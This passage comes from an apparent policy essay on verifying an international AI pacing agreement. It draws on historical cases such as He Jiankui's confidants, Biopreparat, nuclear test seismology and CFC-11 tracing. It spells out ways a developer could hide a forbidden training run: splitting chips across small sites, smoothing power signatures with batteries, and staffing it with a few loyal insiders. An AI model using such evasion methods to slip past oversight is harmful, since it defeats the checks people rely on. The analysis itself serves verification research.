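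Some of the most useful evidence comes from people who disliked the pause. James Watson, who signed the letter and soon regretted it, later complained that for a couple of years regulation had kept him from doing the experiments he wanted. He had little reason to invent a delay he resented. David Baltimore, another signatory, set aside polio studies that used the new technique. But Grace found that Berg, Watson and Singer had all noticed that scientists tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Some scientists may therefore have broken the pause without admitting to themselves that it covered their work.

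The lack of any known breach is reassuring only if a breach would have become public. Suppose there was a 20 percent chance that somebody broke the pause, and a 50 percent chance that the public would have learned of a breach by now if there had been one. Hearing nothing then lowers the 20 percent to about 11 percent (0.1 ÷ 0.9). Laboratory scientists in San Francisco kept the insulin breach of 1977 out of the press for more than half a year, so 50 percent does not seem too low. The pause probably held in the leading laboratories, whose members watched one another, but nobody could know that it held everywhere.

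### He Jiankui's confidants

He Jiankui's experiment is a much better test of informal detection, because there was something to find and many people knew about it. He was a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen who had trained at Rice and Stanford. He wanted to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, in embryos from couples in which the man had HIV.

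The rules against this were clear but weak. Chinese health ministry rules of 2003 forbade the genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction but carried no criminal penalty. The 2015 summit statement called clinical use irresponsible. But in February 2017, a report by the US National Academies said that trials might one day be permissible for serious diseases, under strict oversight and after much more research. A month later, He submitted an ethics statement from a Shenzhen hospital that cited the National Academies to justify editing CCR5, according to GEN's *CRISPR's China Crisis*. The hospital later said that the signatures on the approval appeared to be forged.

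He kept the pregnancies secret from the public, but he was open about much else. In August 2017 he showed data from more than 300 human embryos at a major conference at Cold Spring Harbor in New York. He also confided in American scientists:

- Mark DeWitt of Berkeley, and the ethicists William Hurlbut of Stanford and his son Ben Hurlbut of Arizona State University, discussed embryo editing with him.
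- Stephen Quake, his former adviser at Stanford, had extensive contact with him over several years.
- Matthew Porteus, a Stanford physician who works on gene therapy, heard of the plan in early 2018 and berated him for it.
- Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate at the University of Massachusetts, learned of the pregnancy in April 2018 from an email headed "Success!"

Mello replied that he would "rather not be kept in the loop on this" and that He Jiankui was risking the child's health (Newser's *US Nobelist Knew About Gene-Edited Babies*). Emails that Choi and Marchione (2019) obtained through a public records request show that Mello nevertheless remained an adviser to He's biotech company (*American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies*).

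Michael Deem, He Jiankui's doctoral supervisor at Rice, was his collaborator and confidant. An update to Williams's *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* says that, according to the news site STAT, Deem regularly received data on the research subjects during the trial. Deem denies this through his lawyers. Rice investigated Deem, and he later left the university.

Ryan Ferrell, a public relations specialist whom He Jiankui had hired, listed five dozen people outside the study who knew or suspected what He was doing before it became public (Jon Cohen, 2019, in *The untold story of the circle of trust*). China's health commission, its Academy of Sciences and He's own university all said they had not known.

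The twins were born in October 2018. On 8 November, He's team entered the trial in the Chinese Clinical Trial Registry, about 20 months after the date on the ethics form. Antonio Regalado, a reporter at *MIT Technology Review*, found the entry and published the story on 25 November, two days before the second international summit on genome editing opened in Hong Kong. The Associated Press reported the births within hours. It had been preparing its own story and had told at least three scientists in advance, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Recent Human Germline Editing News*.

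In January 2019 investigators for Guangdong province reported that He had forged the ethics approval, raised his own money to avoid supervision and arranged for other people to take blood tests in place of the men with HIV, who could not legally use fertility treatment. He had recruited eight couples, one of whom withdrew, and two of the women had become pregnant. A third child was born later that year. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended.

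The authorities acted quickly once the story was published, but detection came too late to prevent anything. The public learned of the experiment seven months after Mello did, when two of the three children had already been born.

### Why they kept quiet

*CRISPR'd Babies* (Greely, 2019) lists academics who each say they discouraged He Jiankui. Several suspected he might go ahead anyway, and a few knew of the pregnancies months before the births became public. Most of them disapproved, but they treated their disapproval as a matter between themselves and him.

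Porteus gave the most candid explanation, in Xconomy's *JK Told Me He Was Planning This* (2018). Baltimore had said at the Hong Kong summit that anyone who hears of such a plan should tell someone. Porteus was not sure this was exactly right, because scientists need to trust one another to respect confidences. Porteus thought he could have described the situation to someone more senior and asked for advice without naming He Jiankui. Scientists had no equivalent of the written rules that, as Porteus pointed out, tell doctors when they may break a patient's confidence.

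They also had no obvious place to report their concerns. An American professor worried about a Chinese colleague could have written to He's university, a ministry in Beijing or the organisers of the next summit, but none of them had invited such reports. Until the embryos were in the womb, an informant could have reported only a plan, and might have damaged a colleague's career over an experiment that never took place. Anyone who had seen the ethics approval would have had some reason to think a hospital was supervising the work.

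People who knew about the experiment and kept silent faced few consequences. Francis Collins of the NIH said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment* (2018) that speaking up was an ethical responsibility, not a legal one. Stanford investigated Quake, Porteus and William Hurlbut and cleared them in April 2019.

If n people know a secret, and each independently has a chance q of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

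1 − (1 − q)^n.

If 60 people each independently had a 5 percent chance of reporting, the chance that at least one would report is 95 percent. None of He's 60 confidants is known to have reported him to an authority. Either the typical chance was well below 5 percent, or their decisions were not independent, perhaps because each assumed that someone better placed would act. He had also chosen most of them himself, presumably picking people he expected to keep quiet.

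He Jiankui's case should have been easy to discover in one respect, because he seems to have expected admiration, which is a reason to confide in people. Jon Cohen (2018), in *After last week's shock, scientists scramble to prevent more gene-edited babies*, describes him as among the people most surprised by the outrage. Someone who knew he was breaking an agreement to gain an advantage would have told far fewer people.

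He Jiankui's wish to publish also led to his exposure. He had submitted a paper to *Nature*, and medical journals require researchers to register clinical trials. His registration exposed him. Fredrickson observes that scientists can usually be counted on to announce their discoveries, because the main reward is credit for being first. This greatly helps anyone monitoring academic science, but an AI company can profit from a secret model without publishing anything about it.

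### The World Health Organization's registry and reporting proposals

The World Health Organization (WHO) set up an expert committee on human genome editing in December 2018, within weeks of the news. In 2019 it opened a registry of clinical trials that use genome editing. In its final recommendations in July 2021, the committee also asked the WHO to help create a confidential way to report illegal, unregistered, unethical or unsafe research.

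The registry takes its entries from existing national and regional trial registries, so it contains what researchers have already chosen to declare. Nearly all of the trials are of treatments for patients' body cells, which do not affect their children. It is useful for following the open part of the field, but it is not known to have exposed any secret work on embryos. Had it existed in 2018, He's trial would have appeared there only after the twins were born. (The companies that have since taken an interest in heritable editing need investors, so they are easier to notice than He was.)

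The reporting channel would have addressed the failure more directly, since it would have given Porteus and the others somewhere to report what they knew. There is little sign that anyone has built it. If the WHO did, it would have to pass each report to the government concerned, because it has no power to enter a laboratory or demand records. That might have worked in He's case, because the Chinese government was evidently willing to stop him, but it would be useless where the government itself is breaking the agreement.

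### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official copies, broke the ban from the start. In the early 1970s it founded Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that made vaccines and other civilian products as a cover for weapons work. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, later said that it employed about 30,000 people. Biopreparat's work included using genetic engineering to make plague and other bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

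(The programme was taking shape just as Berg's committee appealed to scientists throughout the world. Soviet geneticists were well behind at the time and may not have been able to do the forbidden experiments, but nobody at Asilomar could have vouched for them.)

The first major clue was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Outsiders could not confirm that the spores had come through the air until after the Soviet Union collapsed, when an American team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson interviewed the victims' families and mapped where the victims had been. The team published its findings in 1994, 15 years after the accident.

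The detailed account came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He defected during a business trip to Paris in October 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty took effect, and told British intelligence what he knew. Britain and the United States raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1990 but did not make Pasechnik's account public. In 1992, when the treaty had been in force for 17 years, Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and Alibek left for the United States.

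Whether large conspiracies leak must depend on the country, since 30,000 people kept this secret for so long. Few of Pasechnik's colleagues were, like him, both senior enough to know the whole programme and trusted enough to travel abroad. Many Biopreparat employees saw only a small part of the work, and those who understood it risked prison if they talked and had no free press to talk to. The same conditions would make insiders a poor safeguard in any agreement that included an authoritarian state, which could stop its leading AI researchers from travelling.

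### What the law protects at AI companies

Employees of American AI companies risk much less than Soviet scientists did, but they can still lose their jobs and valuable shares. In 2024 the press reported that OpenAI had threatened to take back shares departing employees had already earned unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the threat. That June, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies published a letter asking for a right to warn the public. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

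California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for disclosing a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It also protects them if they report violations of the act. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. From 2027, the state's attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports.

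The protection has two limits that matter for a slowdown. First, it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules training runs, and would be among the first to notice a forbidden one, may not qualify. Second, the law lists the people an employee can tell: the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not mention outside evaluators or journalists.

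Reporting a breach of a voluntary pacing agreement might not be protected either, because starting a training run two weeks early is neither illegal nor, by itself, a specific and substantial danger. A simple remedy may be for companies to write the waiting period into the safety framework that the same law requires large developers to publish and follow. Breaking the promise would then probably violate the act, and a safety employee could report it with legal protection.

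The European Union has broader rules on who can report. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has explicitly covered violations of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive protects contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as staff, and lets them go straight to a public authority. An employer that punishes someone for whatever reason after they made a report has to prove that the report was not the reason. In November 2025 the European Commission also opened an online channel where people can report violations anonymously. But the AI Act does not limit the pace of development, so a report that a company was moving too fast would be covered only if the company had also broken one of the act's safety or disclosure duties.

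The United States still has no federal equivalent. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, has not become law. It would protect current and former workers who report violations of federal law, dangers to public safety or security weaknesses that could let someone steal a model. An employee who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and companies could not use employment contracts to remove these rights.

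### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

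The public evidence does not show who is right. A company that gives outside evaluators deep access needs rules about what its staff may tell them, and an employee can break such rules while acting in good faith. A company can also apply a reasonable rule selectively to people whose opinions are inconvenient. To judge between these explanations, an outsider would need to know what information the three shared, what the policy said and how OpenAI had treated similar cases.

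Whoever is right, the dismissals give other employees a reason to avoid evaluators, and California's law does not clearly protect employees who talk to them. An agreement could name the evaluators as protected recipients of disclosures and give employees an independent adviser to consult beforehand. Porteus wanted this kind of advice but had nobody whose job was to give it.

### How many people would know of a secret training run

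The credits on technical reports give a rough upper estimate of how many people know about a training run. Meta named more than 500 people in its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek named about 200 in its report on V3 later that year. Many of them prepared data or tested the finished model and would not have needed to know when a particular run began. A company that wanted to hide a run might manage with a team of a few dozen, although the staff who operate its computers would see that something large was running.

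The formula for He's confidants gives the chance that at least one insider speaks, for different numbers of people and different levels of willingness:

| People who know | 1 in 10,000 would speak | 1 in 1,000 would speak | 1 in 100 would speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (a small core team) | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| 60 (He's outside confidants) | 0.6% | 6% | 45% |
| 500 (everyone credited on a large model) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
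| 30,000 (Biopreparat) | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

On these figures, insiders' willingness to speak matters as much as their number. Biopreparat had 60 times as many insiders as a large AI project, yet its secret lasted more than 14 years, so each insider must have been very unlikely to speak. American AI researchers are probably far more willing. More than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* under their own names, and many of them could easily find another job. If one in 100 would report a breach, a company could hardly hide a run that 500 people knew about. But a company may be least likely to assign employees who favour a slowdown to a secret run.

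Journalists might hear of undisclosed research first. In November 2023, within a week of OpenAI's board dismissing Sam Altman, Reuters reported that the company's researchers had written to the board about a new method called Q*. Other outlets disputed parts of the story, and outsiders could not tell how important the method was. Such leaks are fast but vague, so they would be most useful to an evaluator who could check the story against the company's computing logs the same day.

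Without such a check, insiders are likely to be too slow for a short response window. He's confidants made no known report in seven months. The table also gives only the chance that someone speaks eventually, not the chance that they speak within the first week.

The number of insiders may also fall. A company whose AI does most of the research can staff a project with fewer people, and those who remain are likely to be senior, well paid and loyal. If the group that knows of a run shrinks from 500 to 30, and one person in 100 would report it, the chance that anyone reports it drops from 99 percent to 26 percent. Informal detection would then be weakest at the stage of AI development that advocates of pacing fear most.

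## Measuring compliance from a distance

Instruments in another country can record physical evidence of a banned activity without anyone's permission, whereas an insider has to decide to speak and an auditor sees only what the company allows. Such instruments can detect the shaking from an underground nuclear explosion thousands of kilometres away, or a banned gas that has drifted across a border. Governments call this kind of surveillance national technical means. It works best when the banned activity gives off something that permitted activities do not.

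### The testing pause of 1958 to 1961

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could verify a ban. They had little trouble with explosions in the air or the sea. Deep underground tests were harder, because the only signals that escape are seismic waves, and earthquakes make them too.

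They had data from one such test, Rainier, which the United States carried out in Nevada in 1957. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, the energy of 1,700 tonnes of TNT. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected it no more than 250 miles (about 400 kilometres) away. After an outcry from scientists, the commission changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996).

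The scientists accepted only one way of telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips sideways or downwards, and at some stations the ground first moves down. This method requires clear readings from several stations. The Americans calculated that identifying 90 percent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations, and the Soviets proposed 100 to 110. The conference settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 stations on land, which was supposed to identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the unidentified events, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

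The day after the conference ended, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October. All three countries rushed through more tests before that date. The pause lasted almost three years, although nobody ever built the agreed network.

The American tests of October 1958 made the network look much less capable. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records James Fisk, who had led the American scientists at Geneva, telling officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's. But only two of the eight underground explosions had produced useful readings. In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that looked like five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew the true number was about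 zero.

Romney had overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated what a network could detect. He also used a formula that did not suit Soviet rock. If m is the magnitude of the tremor and Y is the yield in kilotons, the American formula was

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log₁₀ Y.

Seismologists later found that at the main Soviet test site the relation was closer to

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y.

In 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union nearly agreed to ban all underground tests above magnitude 4.75. The negotiators took that magnitude to mean a 19-kiloton explosion, but it would have corresponded to only 2.5 kilotons at the Soviet test site and about 10 in Nevada. Without either side knowing it, the limit would have been four times as strict for the Soviet Union as for the United States.

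American scientists also worked out how a country could cheat. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity would make its signal up to 300 times weaker, which is called decoupling. A government panel thought a tenfold reduction was more realistic. The Soviets were outraged, and asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it. Decoupling was difficult in practice. The United States planned a cavity for an explosion of just 100 tons, at a cost of $3.2 million, but by 1965 it had spent more than that without starting on the cavity.

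The pause ended without any secret test. On 31 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and its first explosion followed the next day. The test series, which included the largest bomb ever exploded, had obviously taken a long time to prepare. An American panel concluded that the Soviets had done much of the research during the pause. The US government, by contrast, had not let its weapons laboratories buy even cable, in case the purchase looked like preparation. It carried out a small underground test two weeks after the first Soviet explosion but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962.

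Instruments picked up the Soviet explosions easily. They could not have picked up the preparation, which the pause did not forbid.

### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

For most of the negotiations, the two sides argued about how many suspicious tremors foreign inspectors could investigate. An American participant explained in an oral history (ADST, 2016) that inspectors would be entitled to visit the source of any suspicious "wiggle on the seismograph". The United States asked for 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets usually offered three. The American figure came from the idea of sampling 20 percent of unidentified events, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003).

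If there are N unidentified events in a year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors pick n of them at random, the chance that they visit the test is n/N. With 100 events, the 20 inspections the Americans originally demanded give a 20 percent chance, and the three the Soviets offered give 3 percent. But by 1962, better data suggested that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 15 unidentified events a year above magnitude 4.75. Three inspections among 12 events give a 25 percent chance, so for tests of that size, improvements in seismology had made the Soviet offer better than the original American demand.

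The negotiators never agreed on the number of inspections. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for 8 to 10, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, but the Soviets would not go above three. Some of the doubts were technical. In December 1961 the United States had exploded a three-kiloton device 350 metres down in New Mexico. Seismologists estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres, which would have classed it as an earthquake under the rules the Soviets had proposed.

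Much of the dispute was about secrecy and politics. Eisenhower had seen inspection as a way to open up Soviet society, and Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted a system that nobody could cheat.

In July 1963 the three governments gave up on a complete ban and agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Their treaty did not mention verification, because each side assumed its own instruments would be enough. Over the next three decades, five nuclear powers and India carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, or about one a week. By the late 1960s, seismologists had reached the monitoring capability that the United States had wanted in 1963. The lack of that capability during the negotiations had helped keep underground testing legal for more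 than thirty years.

### The network behind the 1996 treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. It is not yet in force, because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. The organisation that the treaty set up in Vienna, the CTBTO, has built most of the monitoring network anyway. When complete, it will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* describes four kinds of station:

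- 170 seismic stations measure shock waves in the ground.
- 11 hydroacoustic stations listen for explosions in the ocean, where sound travels so far that a few stations are enough.
- 60 infrasound stations pick up very low-frequency sound waves in the air.
- 80 radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases, which the laboratories help to identify.

By February 2026, 307 of these 337 facilities were certified and operating (CTBTO (2026)). Seismic waves cross the planet in about 20 minutes, so the network can quickly establish the time and rough location of an explosion. Only radioactive traces prove that an explosion was nuclear, and they may take weeks to reach a station or never leave the ground.

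The network can identify explosions of about 0.5 kilotons or more, a tenth of the threshold the Geneva experts hoped for in 1958. Robert Floyd, the organisation's head, said on 6 February that this is roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield (CTBTO (2026)).

The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The first, in 2006, had a magnitude of about 4.1, and the last, in 2017, about 6.1. The formula for the old Soviet test site converts these to roughly 0.3 and 160 kilotons. Most published estimates of the first are between 0.5 and 1 kiloton, so such conversions are rough without calibration for the site. A station in Canada detected radioactive xenon about two weeks after the 2006 test, but no station found any after the 2009 test. In 2013 the gas took 55 days to reach a station in Japan. Defense One's *North Korea Is Testing Not Just Bombs* (2017) explains that xenon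 escapes only if the underground cavity leaks or collapses. The missing xenon mattered little because North Korea had announced its tests.

The network depends partly on the countries it watches, because local institutions run the stations, including those in China. Each station digitally signs its data and has devices that reveal tampering with its equipment, but a host can still cut the connection. The US State Department complained in 2020 that China frequently blocked data from its stations, according to The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. Stations in neighbouring countries can make up for some of the missing data.

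### An earthquake in the Kara Sea

The best-known false alarm came in August 1997, when seismometers recorded a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. American officials already knew of activity at the site, and within two weeks newspapers were reporting a possible secret test. Seismologists outside the government placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the site, and thought it looked like an earthquake. In November, the US government accepted that the tremor had not been a nuclear explosion.

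The two clues were unrelated, although they had seemed to confirm each other. The location should have settled the matter much sooner, since nobody could easily have tested a bomb under the sea floor there without being noticed.

A stronger tremor near China's Lop Nor test site in February 2022 was much easier to identify. At magnitude 4.8, it was large enough for many stations to record well. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, compared the recordings with those of earlier events in the area and found them more like those of past earthquakes than those of past nuclear tests.

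### Two small tremors near Lop Nor

In autumn 2025 President Trump said that Russia and China were testing nuclear weapons and that the United States would resume testing too. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, had hidden it by decoupling, and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China denied this and accused the United States of looking for an excuse to test.

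Floyd replied the same day that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. A Chinese ambassador cited this reply in his country's defence, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). The reply was weak support, because the network would not be expected to identify a test that small. On 17 February, after the United States had given an exact time, Floyd added that the network had recorded two very small tremors 12 seconds apart. His coordinates put them about 60 kilometres apart, although locations for such weak signals are uncertain. The tremors were far too small for the network to establish their cause.

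Another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said the event had a magnitude of about 2.75 and was almost certainly an explosion. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR detected a small signal at the same time but could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that the wave pattern was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, so a natural event was still possible. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) lists three explanations for why the network reported no suspicious event: the test was too small for the network to detect, analysts missed it, or there was no test.

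By the Soviet site's formula, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about five tonnes of TNT. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 National Academies report for the estimate that decoupling in rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A hidden test of 100 to 200 tonnes would then produce the same signal. This calculation extends the formula well below the explosions it was based on, but it shows why the dispute is so hard to settle. The recording fits a small earthquake, a very small explosion, or roughly the kind of test DiNanno described.

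Tests this small have some military value. According to the National Academies report, explosions below 100 tonnes could help a country check that its weapons are safe and develop simple low-yield ones. Tests between 100 tonnes and one kiloton could help it work on better designs. The treaty forbids any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, so some forbidden tests will always be too small for the network to detect.

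The treaty provides for on-site inspections to settle such cases, but only once it is in force. VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, adds that the years since the alleged test make the matter harder to resolve. The United States is pursuing both possible remedies, better detection and site visits. On 30 September it set off chemical explosives with radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of decoupled tests (Reuters, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect*, 2026). A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pushing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites.

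### How scientists traced the CFC-11

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used in insulating foam. It destroys ozone high in the atmosphere, and under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 all countries were supposed to stop producing it by 2010. It is well suited to remote monitoring because it has no known natural source and stays in the air for about 50 years.

Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, so scientists have to distinguish leaks from new production. They start with a simple balance:

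emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed in the air.

Suppose the atmosphere holds 5.2 million tonnes of CFC-11 and the gas lasts 52 years on average, so about 100,000 tonnes disappear each year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have been about 50,000 tonnes. If it falls by 35,000 tonnes in a later year, emissions have risen to about 65,000. If the gas lasts 57 years instead, both emissions estimates drop by about 9,000 tonnes, but the increase is still about 15,000. Scientists can therefore be more confident that emissions rose than about how much was emitted.

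In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes since 2012, give or take 5,000. After considering whether changing winds or the demolition of old buildings could explain the slower decline, they concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again. The measurements suggested a source in eastern Asia but did not identify the country.

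Data from two stations much closer to the source helped narrow down its location. Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and Hateruma, a small Japanese island near Taiwan, record bursts of polluted air when the wind blows from the mainland. A year after Montzka's paper, Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues used weather models to work out where the polluted air had come from. They estimated that emissions from eastern China were 7,000 tonnes a year (give or take 3,000) higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. This increase in eastern China, most of which came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. They could not trace the rest because many parts of the world were too far from any suitable station.

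Investigators on site helped identify the cause. In mid-2018, *The New York Times* and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11. The Chinese authorities inspected factories and acted against illegal producers.

Two papers in 2021 reported that this had apparently worked. Global emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about their 2008–2012 level. Emissions from eastern China fell to 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes a year. Measurements from the same instruments that had exposed the breach showed that it had largely ended, but foam made during the breach will leak for decades.

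Scientists reported the rise about five years after it began and took another year to trace much of it to a region. That was quick enough to protect the ozone layer, which is recovering over decades, but it would be far too slow for an AI agreement with a response window of months.

### What a frontier data centre gives away

Frontier AI needs large data centres, which are hard to hide. The biggest sites take a year or more to build and use as much power as a city. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so operators have to install rows of cooling units outdoors, where satellites can photograph them. The research group Epoch AI publishes estimates of the capacity of the largest AI data centres, based partly on satellite images and building permits.

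Thermal images can contradict official statements. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, had a thermal camera flown over xAI's data centre in Memphis. The images showed 33 gas turbines giving off heat, although the company had applied for a permit for 15 and the city's mayor had said only 15 were running.

Outsiders can estimate from a site's power supply how long it would need for a large training run. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. In practice it might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training. A site with 100 megawatts could run about 70,000 of these chips and reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, in about six weeks. A 10-megawatt site would need more than a year. Newer chips do more with the same power, so an observer who assumed the wrong chip could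 easily be wrong by a factor of two.

A determined government could avoid building anything conspicuous by spreading its chips across many sites. Fourteen sites with 5,000 chips each would match the total capacity of the 100-megawatt site, and each would use only about seven megawatts, which is not unusual for an industrial building. Training across many sites is less efficient, but developers are getting better at it. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024).

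| Signal | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | That a large site exists, often long before it opens | Who will use it, and for what |
| Power and cooling | How much computing the site could do, and roughly how much it is doing | Whether it is training a model or serving customers |
| Chip purchases | How much computing power a company or country has acquired | Where the chips are and what they are doing |
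| Released models | That a company trained a model, and how capable it is | When it did so, and what it has not released |

The first three rows concern capacity. A released model is better evidence of how a company used its chips, and anyone can test it, but it may appear months after training. Evidence from a North Korean nuclear test was also delayed, with xenon reaching Japan 55 days later.

### Telling how the chips are used

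Training and serving customers produce somewhat different patterns in a data centre's power use. Customers' demand rises and falls with the time of day, while a training run can keep the chips busy around the clock. In a large run, thousands of chips also pause together to exchange results or save their work. Meta's report on Llama 3 described power swings of tens of megawatts when this happened.

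An operator can easily mask these power swings by smoothing them with batteries or having chips run meaningless calculations while they wait. Companies have good reason to do this anyway, since sudden swings can damage equipment and disturb the grid. An outsider would also need power readings taken every second or so, which a utility or the operator might have but a passing satellite would not provide.

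Changes in how companies train models make the difference smaller still. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and the developer's software rewards the good ones. Much of the computing goes into producing the answers, which is also what a model does for customers. A company whose AI does much of its research also runs finished models all day, and from outside this would look like heavy chatbot use.

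Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to classify a chip's work from its power use if a well-resourced state were trying to deceive the observer. They consider it more feasible if the observer gets temporary access to the code and can learn how each kind of work affects power use. But the measurement then requires the consent of the party being watched.

Remote monitoring would therefore suit a complete halt much better than the pacing that Amodei proposes. If everyone had agreed to switch a data centre off, a satellite could detect any substantial heat, which would be evidence of a breach. If a company may serve customers and do safety research but not use its newest model to build the next one, the heat would look much the same whether it complied or not. A limit on new large data centres would also be fairly easy to check from orbit, but it would slow development less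 than one might expect, because companies keep learning to do more with the chips they have.

### Why laboratory biology is almost invisible

The biological pauses could not have relied on remote measurement. A scientist can join two pieces of DNA in a test tube, in a laboratory that looks like any other and uses little power. He Jiankui needed little more than a fertility clinic's equipment and some materials that researchers can order by post. The bird flu experiments required high-containment laboratories, which are easier to find, but scientists also use them for permitted work on vaccines and natural viruses. A satellite image of the Wuhan Institute of Virology could not have shown how fast a hybrid virus was growing in its mice.

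Biological weapons programmes are larger, but they can hide among ordinary factories, as Biopreparat did. Biopreparat's laboratories and the military's were built to contain microbes, so the better their safety equipment worked, the less outsiders could detect. The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk gave outsiders a clue only because that equipment had failed.

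## Counting chips and inspecting sites

Outsiders who cannot detect an activity may still be able to track something it requires. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips. Both inputs are expensive, and few places can make them. An agreement can therefore require each party to declare its stock and report every transfer. Inspectors then check the declared sites and search for undeclared ones.

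Governments have counted nuclear material and inspected the sites that hold it for more than half a century, and many proposals for AI borrow from their system. Its worst failure was in searching for undeclared material and sites.

### Accounting for nuclear material

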